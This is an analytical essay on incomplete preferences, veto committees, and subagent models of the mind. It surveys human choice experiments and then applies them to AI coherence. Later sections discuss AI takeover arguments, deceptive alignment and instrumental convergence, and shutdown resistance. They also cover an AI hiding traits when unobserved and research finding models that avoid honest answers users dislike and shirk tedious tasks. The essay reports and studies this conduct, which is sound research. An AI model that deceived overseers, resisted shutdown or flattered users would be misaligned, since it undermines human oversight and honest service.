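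They could agree beforehand that John will let mushroom go for anchovy and David will let anchovy go for pepperoni. Whether this is fair depends on how often each offer comes. Suppose that over 100 nights they start with mushroom on 50 and anchovy on 50. Anchovy is on offer on 10 of the mushroom nights, and pepperoni on 40 of the anchovy nights. If both men give up their vetoes, David loses out. Wentworth and Lorell's solution is to draw lots when the contract is signed. Here, John gives up his veto for certain and David gives up his with a probability of 25%. These are the expected results, with invented numbers of nights:

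| Arrangement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's points | John's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 50 | 50 | 0 | 200 | 150 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 40 | 20 | 40 | 180 | 220 |
| Contract with lots | 40 | 50 | 10 | 210 | 160 |

The lots keep the expected number of anchovy nights at 50, so the contract's only effect is to turn 10 nights of mushroom into 10 nights of pepperoni. Both men gain as long as each prefers pepperoni to mushroom, whatever numbers we use for their tastes.

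The same trick works whenever a committee prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that members will keep making such deals until no such case remains, and they show that the committee's preferences then fit a utility function. One of their readers used a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi to describe this function. If the members and the group all maximize expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever every member is, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of theirs. With equal weights, pepperoni scores 5, anchovy 4 and mushroom 3. This order holds as long as neither man's weight is more than twice the other's. The theorem doesn't fix the weights, and it allows David's to be zero.

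### What the contract assumes

John and David have to expect roughly the same offers to agree on a contract. Suppose David thinks anchovy will be on offer on only 2 of the mushroom nights, while John still expects 10. Under the contract with lots, David expects to gain 4 points from those nights and lose 10 on the nights when anchovy gives way to pepperoni, so he refuses. In this case no other pair of probabilities would suit them both. Wentworth and Lorell point out that people who disagree about the odds can also bet with each other, which might make a deal possible.

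The members look far enough ahead to sign a contract, but while trading they judge each offer only by the pizza in front of them and never accept a worse one in the hope of exchanging it later. Wentworth and Lorell call this inconsistent myopia, and think it is reasonable if something else, such as a designer or natural selection, sets the preferences in advance and the members then follow them blindly. If the members look ahead while trading, the contract has to specify a policy that changes with new information rather than a fixed ranking.

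Commenters raised practical obstacles. A contract's drawbacks can outweigh its benefits, and the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem shows that two parties with private information can't always reach a deal that would benefit both. Irreversible steps can also prevent agreement. If two castaways are dying and a boat may have room for one, neither will agree to die now in exchange for a better outcome later. Another commenter observed that drawing lots captures only part of the available gain, since David usually keeps his veto. The reply was that the argument only has to show that the vetoes alone are not the best arrangement, so the contract doesn't have to be the best one.

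Enforcement is a larger problem for parts of a mind. David would do better still, with 220 points, if John gave up his veto and David kept his own. John has the same temptation, so without a court or a shared reputation, each has a reason to cheat. A person who agrees with themselves to run on Mondays and rest on Tuesdays faces a similar temptation on Monday evening. Ainslie's personal rules are one way such a bargain could hold.

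### Thornley's other way to choose

Thornley replied that the pizza example is a problem for only one decision rule, under which a shortsighted committee vetoes any step that a member dislikes. His alternative, the Caprice Rule, compares whole sequences of trades. It excludes a sequence if another available one is at least as good for every member and better for at least one. The chooser then picks arbitrarily from the remaining sequences.

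If John and David know that they can go from mushroom to anchovy and then to pepperoni, the rule excludes staying with mushroom, because pepperoni is better for both. So they take the anchovy, and may then stop there or go on to pepperoni. They get the benefit of the contract without signing one, and they still don't rank anchovy against pepperoni.

He argued that choosers who foresee the later trade can follow his rule, and that those who don't foresee it never learn what they missed, so the loss gives them no reason to change. He compared this to failing to buy a lottery ticket that would have won.

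Thornley agreed that an outside designer might still want to fill the gaps, but argued that this helps only when some opportunities are likelier than others. Suppose that a career in music may lead to a better accounting job, or a career in accounting to a better music job, and that the two are equally likely. Someone who chooses accounting with probability p misses the better version of what they chose with this probability:

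0.5 × p + 0.5 × (1 − p) = 0.5

The value of p makes no difference, so committing to one career in advance doesn't help.

Wentworth objected that real choosers rarely know which offers are coming, so John and David may accept anchovy and never be offered pepperoni. Thornley answered that they can treat the anchovy as a gamble with some chance of leading to pepperoni. They may be unable to rank that gamble against mushroom, and then either choice is reasonable.

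A commenter disagreed, arguing that keeping the mushroom is a mistake because taking the anchovy leads to something better than mushroom if pepperoni turns up, and to something incomparable with mushroom if it doesn't. Thornley counts a choice as a mistake only if the alternative is at least as good in every case, and an incomparable outcome doesn't meet that requirement. Most of the dispute is about this definition. I would rather have a standard under which a choice is never a mistake merely for failing to beat something incomparable, though that preference is a judgment about rationality rather than a theorem.

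Thornley conceded a different weakness. An agent with a gap in its preferences has no clear reason to keep it, because however the agent fills the gap, it will never choose something it now considers worse.

### Petersen's proof

Petersen (2023) formalized this kind of rule in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent considers the plans that are still acceptable and picks any that was not strictly worse than another such plan earlier on. He proved that an agent following it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The proof covers uncertain outcomes and agents that plan ahead in different ways, though one version assumes that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

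Petersen also asked whether such an agent's choices would gradually fill the gaps in its preferences, a process he calls trammelling. This can happen when unexpected options appear. Suppose John and David pass up pepperoni for anchovy, and someone then unexpectedly offers them mushroom. They don't rank mushroom against anchovy, but they rank it below the pepperoni they gave up, so the rule makes them keep the anchovy, as if they preferred it.

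He proved that this effect has a limit. Without cheese and sausage, the pizzas fall into two groups that can't be compared with each other, one containing mushroom and pepperoni and the other only anchovy. Pepperoni and anchovy are the best in their groups, and the choice between them stays open however many offers come. If no new options appear, no gaps close. Petersen did not work out the cases that combine unexpected options with chance events, and his treatment of agents that know all their options in advance relies on a conceptual argument.

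A critic replied that the rule only moves the problem to the start, because once the agent picks a plan, it behaves as if it had complete preferences that favor that plan. Petersen answers that the agent could equally well have picked another plan, and has no reason to steer toward this one. He compares it to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred hay.

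Both are right about different things. The mule's plan is enough to predict what it will do next, but to learn what it values, we need to see what it does on other days. The same holds for someone who happened to pick accounting over music and then spent thirty years as an accountant. Their work history looks like a preference for accounting, but we can't rerun their life to see whether they would choose it again.

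The debate has since moved to AI. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents with deliberate gaps in their preferences so that they don't resist shutdown. For the theory of mind, the debate shows that a mind can be consistent, in the sense of never wasting an opportunity, without a single ranking of its options. A mind with gaps in its preferences has to look ahead to achieve this, and a committee that only vetoes will sometimes fail.

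### Whether the committee is in the brain

Wentworth suggested in 2019 that his argument gave a theoretical basis for the idea that humans contain competing subagents. One reader answered that people who talk about parts of the mind usually mean more than gaps in the mind's preferences. The pizza eater could be a program with the single rule "accept a swap if it adds a topping and removes none." It would make exactly the same choices as the two-member committee, but no part of it would want pepperoni or argue with another part.

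We also can't tell from the choices who the members are. If we replaced the pepperoni and mushroom members with two who care about both toppings, one preferring pepperoni and the other mushrooms, the new members would veto the same swaps. Order dimension is therefore the number of rankings we need to describe a set of choices, and we can't infer from it how many processes made them. Lucius Bushnaq, who defends utility functions as a way of predicting behavior, likewise points out that the theorems of decision theory don't require an agent to represent its preferences anywhere in its algorithms.

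The descriptions can also be too flexible. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) notes that a utility function can cover an agent's whole history, including its actions, not just what it ends up owning. The person who pays three cents to get back to water may therefore enjoy changing drinks. Splitting states by their history, as with the traveler, has the same effect. Any behavior becomes consistent if we split states finely enough, so calling a person consistent is informative only if we decide beforehand which differences they are allowed to care about.

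Wentworth also conjectured that behavior like a committee's seldom evolves without an actual committee. He reasoned that evolution works by small changes, and that if a brain consists of subagents, a mutation that alters one of them leaves a different committee that still avoids cycles. In a brain built some other way, most mutations would disturb the delicate arrangement that kept it from wasting resources. He offered no simulation or biological case, and the conjecture assumes that the committee's voting rule survives the mutation too. If a veto turned into a majority vote, the cycles could return.

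His later argument also counts against it. If vetoes waste opportunities and natural selection can set preferences in advance, selection should favor brains whose parts have already struck the bargain. Such a brain would act like a single maximizer. To explain why human brains still contain a committee, we would have to identify what prevented the bargain, such as the difficulty of enforcing it.

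To find a committee, researchers would have to examine the underlying mechanisms. If two processes can each veto a choice, disabling one should end its vetoes but not the other's. The brain-damage experiments on habits in rats come close to this test, but the two systems they separate appear to estimate the same reward. Evidence for Wentworth's committee would have to show circuits that still assign value to different things when they have the same information.

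## What the models predict about human preferences

We can't tell from people's choices how many processes their minds contain, but a model of the mind can still predict those choices wrongly. Two rival accounts don't divide the mind into parts. In the noisy-valuation account, a person has one ranking of their options and makes random errors in applying it. In the constructed-preference account, people often have no ranking until someone asks for one, and then they work it out from whatever comes to mind.

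| Situation | One ranking with noise | Preferences constructed on the spot | Parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers to swap A for B, or B for A | Accepts at least one of them fairly often | May refuse both, if reasons to keep things come to mind first | Refuses both, if each part has a veto |
| The same choice in a new mood or setting | Scattered reversals | Reversals that follow the setting | Reversals that follow whichever parts are active |
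| Seeing one's own inconsistency | Corrects it | Depends on which reasons come up | Corrects it unless a strongly weighted part objects |

Parts and constructed preferences predict much the same behavior, so experiments of this kind mainly test the idea of a single fixed ranking.

### How consistent people are

In *Ever Since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) had people divide a budget among three tickets 50 times, at different prices. Each ticket paid out in one of three equally likely events.

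The researchers scored consistency by how much money a person's contradictions might waste. Suppose someone spends $10 on basket A when basket B would have cost $9.50, and later spends $10 on basket B when A would have cost $9. The first purchase implies that they prefer A, and the second implies that they prefer B. If both budgets had been just under $9.50, they could not have afforded B the first time, and there would be no contradiction. The score is therefore 0.95, and the person may be wasting up to 5% of their money.

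Only 16.1% of participants were perfectly consistent, but 63.1% scored above 0.95, so most people chose roughly as if they had a single ranking. A stricter test also counts choosing a plainly inferior gamble as a mistake. The three events were equally likely, so nobody should buy more of an expensive ticket than of a cheap one. Swapping the amounts would give the same chances for less money. On this test, only 28.0% scored above 0.95, and nobody had a perfect score.

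The experiment also bears on committees that decide by majority. Such a committee always gives the same answer about the same two options, so its choices conflict only in circles of three or more, as with coffee, tea and water. But every participant who contradicted themselves had at least one pair of choices that conflicted directly. This test is indirect because participants chose from a range of combinations, and a majority vote among so many options may have no winner.

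Some people are much more consistent than others. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) found that a one-standard-deviation increase in consistency was associated with 15–19% more household wealth. In a 2010 draft, Choi and colleagues reported that people with more income or education scored higher on consistency. This fits the idea that many inconsistencies are errors, which skill and attention reduce. Someone who thinks the mind is made of parts could answer that people with less inner conflict save more, or that dividing a small budget gives the parts little to disagree about.

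### Refusing to trade in either direction

The pizza eater with a veto committee keeps whichever pizza they have. Jack Knetsch observed something similar in 1989, when he gave some students a mug and others a chocolate bar, then offered them a swap. About 90% of each group kept what they had, but among students who were free to choose either item, 56% took the mug. If each student had simply ranked the two items, about 44% of those with mugs should have traded.

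This reluctance to part with one's possessions is called the endowment effect. A single agent who minds losses more than they enjoy gains would also refuse both swaps, so the effect doesn't require a committee. It also depends on experience. When John List offered similar swaps at a sports-card show, nearly half of the professional dealers traded, compared with fewer than a quarter of other visitors. Dealers may think of goods as stock to sell, which would give the members of any committee a common measure of value.

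A more direct method is to let people say they can't rank two options. Economists already have models of people who can't rank some options, and these models amount to veto committees. In Truman Bewley's model, a person has several estimates of the odds and prefers one gamble to another only if the first is better on every estimate. Robert Aumann's model uses several utility functions instead of several estimates.

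In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) asked over 1,300 people to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. A program used their answers to estimate their preferences, then made a choice for them in a question they never saw. Participants therefore had a reason to skip any comparison that might mislead the program. In the main sample, 39% skipped at least one because they didn't know which gamble they preferred, but such skips occurred in only about 3% of comparisons. With more complex and ambiguous gambles, 76% did so at least once.

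When the researchers told people the exact probability, the same percentage still had comparisons they couldn't make, so the researchers concluded that people were mostly unsure of their tastes rather than the odds. When people had to choose, their preferences formed cycles (such as A over B, B over C, and C over A) far more often than when they were free to skip, and 95% reversed at least one preference they had stated when skipping was allowed.

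In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) let participants hand a decision to chance and found that about half behaved as a version of Bewley's model predicts. But someone who can rank all the options may also want to randomize, because they dislike unknown odds. If I bet on one of two shapes being larger, I don't know my chance of winning, whereas flipping a coin to choose my bet gives me exactly a 50% chance whichever shape is larger.

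Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, separated these motives by asking 218 people to bet on shapes. For each bet, participants also stated the known odds of winning that they considered equally good, and could give a range. They randomized between the bets in 63% of rounds. Of these rounds, 32% fit indifference and 38% fit a dislike of unknown odds. The remaining 30% did not fit even a very broad class of complete preferences.

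Two of the comparisons were about equally hard. People picked the larger of two squares 58% of the time and the larger of two rectangles 55% of the time. Yet they gave a range for at least one bet in 54% of the rectangle rounds, compared with 32% of the square rounds. Rectangles can differ in both height and width, so we would expect this result if one process judged by height, another by width, and neither could override the other. But these processes would all serve the same goal of winning the bet, so the result supports the idea of several standards of judgment more than the idea of several agents.

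Not every experiment points toward incompleteness. The economist Bouacida tried to identify all the options people considered best in each menu, and found that a complete and stable ranking could explain 40% of the choices. Allowing for incomplete preferences did not increase that share, but allowing choices to depend on the menu raised it to 96%.

### Changes of context and mood

Bouacida's 96% figure supports the idea that different coalitions of parts control behavior in different settings. However, a model that allows choices to change with every menu would fit many choices even if it were wrong.

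Mood raises a similar difficulty. *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* cites research by Eldar and colleagues, who suggest that moods track whether things are going better or worse than expected. An animal that finds more fruit than usual may be right to search in new places, because spring may be coming. So a single agent would also choose differently in a good mood.

We can distinguish coalitions from noise by checking whether answers change together. Suppose each of two answers changes on 20% of occasions. If the changes are independent errors, both answers will change on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of occasions. If both change whenever a new coalition takes over, they will change together on 20%. A single agent whose expectations vary with its mood could also produce the second pattern, but telling that agent the true odds should remove most of the difference between its answers, while parts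 that value different things would still disagree.

### Showing people their own contradictions

Sotala notes that experiments often reveal inconsistency by asking different groups differently worded versions of a question. If the same people see both versions, many notice the conflict and avoid it. His model predicts that people correct such inconsistencies by default.

*When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) tested whether people regard their inconsistencies as errors. The experiment first asked participants which rules they wanted their choices to follow. One was transitivity, which says that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Participants who accepted a rule let it make a choice for them, possibly for real money. Participants accepted the standard rules about 85% of the time, but deliberately absurd opposites of those rules only about 10% of the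 time.

Participants then chose between gambles and often broke rules they had accepted. When they saw the conflicts, they changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases and gave up the rule in 13%. In just over a third of cases, they kept both the rule and the choices that broke it.

Later work suggests that people correct themselves less readily. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalyzed the data rule by rule. People corrected violations of the standard rule more than violations of its opposite for only two of the six rules. One was transitivity. Under the other, someone who picks coffee from a menu of coffee, tea and water should also pick it from a menu of coffee and tea. In a new experiment on this second rule, 451 participants corrected an average of 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. Bayle and colleagues suspect that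 people often fail to recognize violations of the more complicated rules.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, dropped the absurd rules, which may have made the standard ones look better. They also used gambles that gave people a reason to break the rules:

| Probability | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble pays | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
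| Second gamble pays | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles offer a 20% chance of €30, but the first has a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%, so the first is better. But someone who picks it has a 20% chance of getting nothing and seeing that the other gamble would have paid €30. About 52% of the 237 participants picked the worse gamble in at least one of two problems like this.

Participants later reviewed all their choices and the rules. The researchers could clearly classify a violation in about a quarter of cases. About 70% of these violations were deliberate, meaning the person kept breaking the rule and finally rejected it. About 30% were mistakes, which the person corrected while endorsing the rule. For the kind of gamble in the table, deliberate violations and mistakes were about equally common.

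People may correct themselves more when the decision resembles one they face in life. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 students about hypothetical retirement investments and pointed out contradictions in their answers. The students' reconsidered choices were more consistent with almost all of the rules tested.

Sotala's prediction holds for some simple rules, but it often needs the exception for cases where a part objects. Fear of regret is a plausible source of the objection, and researchers could test this by promising never to reveal what the rejected gamble would have paid. If people then corrected more of their violations, the fear had probably been stopping them. But a person without separate parts who dislikes regret would react the same way.

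The people who kept both the rule and the violation are more like Maud, since they endorsed a standard and knowingly failed to follow it. They may have had conflicting parts, or they may not have thought the inconsistency was worth fixing.

### How many selves a model can have

A theorist who can add selves freely can explain almost any pattern of choices. Suppose a person chooses one drink from every menu of two or more drinks from coffee, tea and water. Three menus have two drinks and one has all three, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible patterns. Only 6 of them fit a single strict ranking of the drinks.

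Two selves can fit all 24 possible patterns of choice among three drinks if we decide afterwards which self was in charge of each choice. Suppose the person picks tea from the full menu. We give one self the ranking tea, coffee, water and the other the reverse. The first self explains the choice of tea, and whichever drink the person picks from a pair, one of the two selves prefers it. With ten drinks there are 1,013 menus of two or more drinks, but ten selves are always enough if each has a different favorite.

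Economists have studied this problem in more realistic models, where selves with conflicting preferences compromise. Jerry Green and Daniel Hojman showed that such a compromise can account for choices that no single ranking fits. Attila Ambrus and Kareen Rozen proved that, for a broad class of these models and under an added assumption, five selves per inconsistency are generally enough to account for a person's choices.

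The model becomes testable again if we fix the selves and say in advance when each is in charge. Suppose one self makes all of a person's choices before 9 AM and another makes the rest, and we see the person choose from every menu at both times. There are 24 × 24 = 576 possible patterns of choice, and the model allows only 6 × 6 = 36 of them.

Adding more selves may also fail to improve a model's fit. *Revealed preferences for dynamically inconsistent models* (2023) examines models in which a different self decides in each period. One of its results is that, under an assumption about the data, a model fits just as well if every self after the first has the same preferences. For Maud, this would mean that one planner and one later self could explain her choices as well as a new self every hour. The paper suggests experiments in which people make a plan and later return to the laboratory to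 revise it.

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine's dual-self model has a patient long-run self and a series of short-run selves that care only about the present. The long-run self can overrule a short-run self, but at a cost. In a simple version:

value of resisting = present value + future value − c × (value of the temptation − present value)

Suppose staying in bed is worth 6 to Maud, and getting up is worth 2 now and 6 later. If c is 0.25, getting up is worth 2 + 6 − 0.25 × (6 − 2) = 7, so she gets up. Getting up would be worth 8 without the temptation, so she should be willing to pay up to 1 the night before to remove the temptation. We could calculate c from the most she would pay, then use it to predict what she does on a different morning. If cold lowers the present value of getting up to 1, the total is 1 + 6 − 0.25 × (6 − 1) = 5.75. That is less than the 6 for staying in bed, so she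 should stay in bed, and the model would be wrong if she got up.

Fudenberg and Levine recognized that the formula also describes one person who finds resisting temptation unpleasant. Fixing the number of selves makes the theory testable, but passing the test would not show that there are two agents.

### What would count as evidence for several agents

The ranges people reported in the betting experiment are hard to explain with one noisy ranking. Halevy and colleagues point out that a leading model of people's uncertainty about their own judgments still predicts a single number. Models in which gathering information takes effort generally predict that people have a definite preference once they stop gathering it. But a single person could also report a range because their preferences are incomplete or because they construct them when asked.

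People's willingness to restrict their own later choices doesn't settle whether they contain more than one agent either, because a single process whose preferences change over time would also restrict its later choices. The clearest sign of a second agent would still be a part of the person that keeps finding new ways to defeat a plan the person endorses. The experiments with gambles couldn't have detected such a part, because participants had no plan of their own for it to defeat.

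## What human inner conflict suggests about the coherence of AI agents

Writers on AI risk often imagine a superintelligent system that pursues one goal, such as making paperclips, at the expense of everything else. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), an AI researcher, questions whether such a system would be single-minded. He writes that humans, apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, are "a hot mess of inconsistent, self-undermining, irrational behavior".

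The argument from human conflict to AI has five steps:

1. Humans are generally intelligent.
2. Humans do not consistently maximize anything.
3. So a mind can be generally intelligent without being a consistent maximizer.
4. So an advanced AI doesn't have to be one either.
5. An AI would have to be one to take over the world, so a takeover is less likely than it seemed.

The second step is true, but people aren't hopelessly inconsistent. When they divided small budgets among gambles, most chose roughly as if they had a single ranking of the options. The fourth step follows from the others but shows only what is possible. Similarly, birds show that a flying machine could flap its wings, yet airplanes don't. To conclude that advanced AI will probably be conflicted, we need to identify a cause of human conflict that AI systems share.

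The fifth step is the weakest. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* notes that exact maximization takes too much computation for any physical system, so real agents only approximate it. A thermostat approximates it badly, and a system that bought land and research to keep a room at 68 degrees would come much closer. Humans may not be very far along this spectrum, but *Counterarguments* describes them as close enough to maximizers "to be alarming".

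### Shard theory

Alex Turner, who reported early success with Internal Double Crux, and Quintin Pope proposed a shared cause in 2022. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, summarizes their theory. A shard is an influence on decisions, created by reinforcement and activated by certain situations. For example, seeing a friend smile activates a person's reward center. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke, making them more likely in similar situations.

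On this theory, a warm bed activates one of Maud's shards, and another is active when she plans her week. Neither needs a model of the other or a strategy against it. Shards therefore resemble the parts that Sotala later described as clusters of beliefs and values that become active at different times.

Developers also use reinforcement to train AI systems, so the same process might give an AI many context-dependent values instead of one goal. In the essay series *Shard Theory*, Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) call humans "an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment". They compare AI training to the learning a person does within a lifetime, and consider evolution a bad analogy for training.

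If they are right, some familiar arguments about AI risk need revision. *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, a post on the same subject, gives two examples. One is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would all seek power and resources to achieve them. The other is deceptive alignment, in which an AI pretends to share its trainers' goals so that they won't change its own. The post argues that an AI would protect its goals this way only if they were unusually coherent. Both problems might still occur in a less coherent system, perhaps in a different form.

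The theory is less certain than its use in these arguments suggests. ErisApprentice (2024) compared it with research in psychology and neuroscience and found that it fits conditioning well but leaves out top-down influences. For example, someone who decides to become an early riser may act differently in situations where they have not yet been rewarded for it. One LessWrong reader asked which neurons make up a shard and whether they change over time. Another objected that, according to twin studies, some of the variation in human biases is genetic. If genes contribute to human inner conflict, an AI that learns only from training may lack that source of conflict.

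### Why conflict may not keep AI safe

Sotala answered the argument from human conflict in 2023. He agreed that conflict is a real obstacle for any complex mind, but thought that AI could become much more unified than people are. In his view, trauma makes people less unified, therapy and some kinds of meditation make them more unified, and a designer could build mechanisms with the same unifying effect into an AI. The evidence that these practices have lasting effects is mostly personal experience, so it's a weak basis for predicting what a designer could do.

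His argument from social life, which doesn't depend on therapy, is that if other people punish a trait, a person benefits from suppressing it in public and expressing it when nobody is watching. The person then has both the desire and a habit of hiding it. An AI trained for a single goal wouldn't have this reason to be inconsistent, but one trained to give answers that most people find acceptable might have almost as much reason as humans do.

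Sotala concluded that the first superintelligent AI would probably be too conflicted to take over the world, but that this doesn't help much, because developers will keep trying. If each new system has a 10% chance of being unified enough, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 20 systems is unified enough is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

A reader suggested that training might make the parts of an AI cohere, perhaps because the part with the most stable goals would win. Sotala expected training to remove outright contradictions but not the parts themselves, since specialized systems are more efficient and no central process can consider every memory at once. The reader replied that a scientist who uses a program to predict how proteins fold is still one agent with a tool. Efficiency explains why a mind would have specialized parts, but not why those parts would have goals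 of their own.

Language models also have a source of inconsistency that people lack. They learn to continue text by many different writers, and another reader argued that this lets them take on a wider range of characters than any human actor can. Further training narrows this range to a helpful assistant, but users have found prompts that bring out other characters.

An AI with inner conflicts can still do harm. A commenter pointed out that an AI is dangerous if it pursues a harmful goal competently enough that humans can't stop it, whether or not it maximizes anything. Sotala answered that the original argument was only about one AI rapidly taking over the world. For other risks, occasional failures may be enough to cause harm. A system that acted on a harmful aim in one in a thousand conversations would do so 1,000 times in a million conversations.

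### Treating an agent as a coalition

Some researchers use inner conflict as a starting point for a general theory of agents. In Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit, who leads a research group on systems made up of humans and AIs, builds on active inference, which extends predictive processing to action. When a prediction is wrong, the brain can either revise it or change the world to match it. Someone who predicts they will be holding a cup of tea can make this true by picking one up.

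The theory includes "fixed priors", predictions that the brain can't revise, such as a normal body temperature. Without them, such a brain would seek only predictable surroundings. A person who feels cold can't learn to expect the cold, so they learn to expect to be wearing a sweater outdoors, and this expectation works as a goal. Kulveit thinks that evolution attached a general predictor to older systems for controlling temperature, food, mating and perhaps status.

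People's drives may conflict because satisfying one of the systems that regulate the body can disturb another. A language model has no body temperature to regulate. Kulveit says the main difference is that language models lack a fast loop between acting and perceiving. When he moves his hand, what he sees changes at once, whereas a model's output affects its later training slowly, if at all. Both differences make it harder to infer anything about language models from people's conflicting drives.

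Kulveit also works on hierarchical agency, the problem of describing agents that consist of smaller agents. Richard Ngo took up a similar problem in March 2025 under the name "coalitional agency". He wants a theory that applies equally to parts of a person, whole people, companies and countries. By "subagent" he means a roughly consistent cluster of beliefs and goals. A subagent might be a few desires about a single object if the standard of consistency is strict, or a whole ideology if it is looser.

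Ngo doubts that a coalition should maximize a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Suppose Alice and Bob each value cakes in proportion to how many they get. The coalition then has no way to value fairness between them. It gives every cake to whoever has the larger weight, and if the weights are equal, it doesn't care who gets them.

A commenter replied that equal weights could suit both Alice and Bob. Suppose that on half of all days the coalition can make 12 cakes for Alice or 10 for Bob, and on the other half the reverse. If it always splits its resources equally, each gets 6 cakes on good days and 5 on bad ones, an average of 5.5. If it gives everything to whoever it can make more cakes for that day, each averages 6. Ngo agreed that this works in an ideal case. But Alice and Bob would have reason to misstate the resources their cakes require, and whoever found out that they would get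 no more cake would have reason to break the deal. Wentworth and Lorell's contract between the owners of a pizza has the same enforcement problem.

Ngo therefore looks for incentive-compatible procedures, in which each member does best by being honest and keeping to the rules. When two people share a cake, for example, one can cut it and the other choose a piece. For a mind, he considers three procedures:

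- **A prediction market for beliefs.** Subagents bet on what will happen, and those that predict well gain influence.
- **An auction for actions.** Subagents bid for the right to carry out a plan, and the winner pays its bid and receives the reward. A subagent that expects a reward of 5 but bids 8 loses 3 if its expectation is correct.
- **A vote on values.** The coalition picks an option at random, with chances in proportion to the votes.

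In Sotala's model, a protector can keep winning the bidding because of a danger that no longer exists, whereas in Ngo's auction it would lose influence with each false alarm and eventually have none.

Random voting encourages compromise. Suppose half of Maud's votes favor getting up at 6 and half favor 8, and each side values its own choice at 10 points and the other's at 0. Each side can expect 5 points from the random draw. If both sides give 7 points to getting up at 7, they do better by switching their votes to that time. But random voting also rewards extreme opening demands. The side that wants to sleep could vote for noon until the other side made a larger concession.

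Ngo calls this work vague and tentative. Another commenter argued that two members with good information would choose a deal that neither could improve on without hurting the other, which again amounts to maximizing the weighted sum. The procedures matter most when members can lie or cheat. We don't know whether the processes in a brain or a language model can do either, so for now the theory is more useful for designing agents than for describing existing ones.

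### How consistent language models' choices are

Researchers can test the coherence of language models directly. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which they preferred. The researchers then fitted a single ranking with noise. In their formula, the utility of each outcome varies around an average:

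chance of choosing x over y = Φ((average of x − average of y) ÷ √(variance of x + variance of y))

Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If x averages 2, y averages 1 and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The ranking fitted the choices of more capable models better. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips. The researchers could also estimate the utilities from the models' internal activity. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option over 60% of the time.

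This looks like evidence against inner conflict, but the method can hide some inconsistencies. The researchers asked about pairs in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picked the first option would seem indifferent, even though its choices depended entirely on the order. The fitted rankings can also contradict a model's stated preferences. GPT-4o's ranking implied that it would trade about 10 American lives for one Japanese life, though Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny such a preference when asked directly.

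Mazeika and colleagues also offered GPT-4o a choice between $1,000 now and other amounts after 1 to 60 months. Its answers fit hyperbolic discounting much better than exponential discounting. They take this as a sign that larger models give considerable weight to the future. But hyperbolic discounting also makes Ainslie's successive selves disagree, and GPT-4o's preferences would reverse in the same way if it applied the same curve at every date. The experiment didn't test this, and GPT-4o may just have reproduced a human pattern from its training text.

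Because these models did not have to act on their choices, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, carry out the tasks they picked. When the models chose between questions to answer, more capable models again had fewer preference cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. Excluding models that strongly favored one position weakened the correlation to −0.60. For choices between professional tasks, the correlation after the same exclusion was only −0.25 and was not statistically significant.

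Wang and colleagues also found preferences that seem to conflict with the models' training as helpful assistants. They had models choose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. With the same pair of lengths, models picked the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. Models also avoided questions whose honest answer the user wouldn't want to hear. The estimated effect implies that models would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven.

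The researchers didn't first ask the models which task they ought to do, so we can't tell whether this is procrastination. The behavior would be closer to akrasia if a model answered that it should take the longer list and then chose the shorter one.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found another gap between words and behavior. They asked seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, to choose between outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and policies. A single ranking predicted 94.4% of the choices not used to fit it. But according to Wang and colleagues, using these preferences as incentives had no reliable effect on the models' performance. Maud feels drawn to the plan she abandons, whereas these models may state preferences that don't motivate them at all.

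### Several rankings in one model

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) challenge the idea that a language model's preferences reflect a single noisy ranking. They had seven open-weight models compare every pair of items within each of four sets of 50. The models judged which joke was funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life.

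If the answers came from one ranking with independent noise, then whenever A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The models broke this rule more often than noise could explain, even when the wording and order of the questions stayed the same. GPT-OSS 20B, for instance, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

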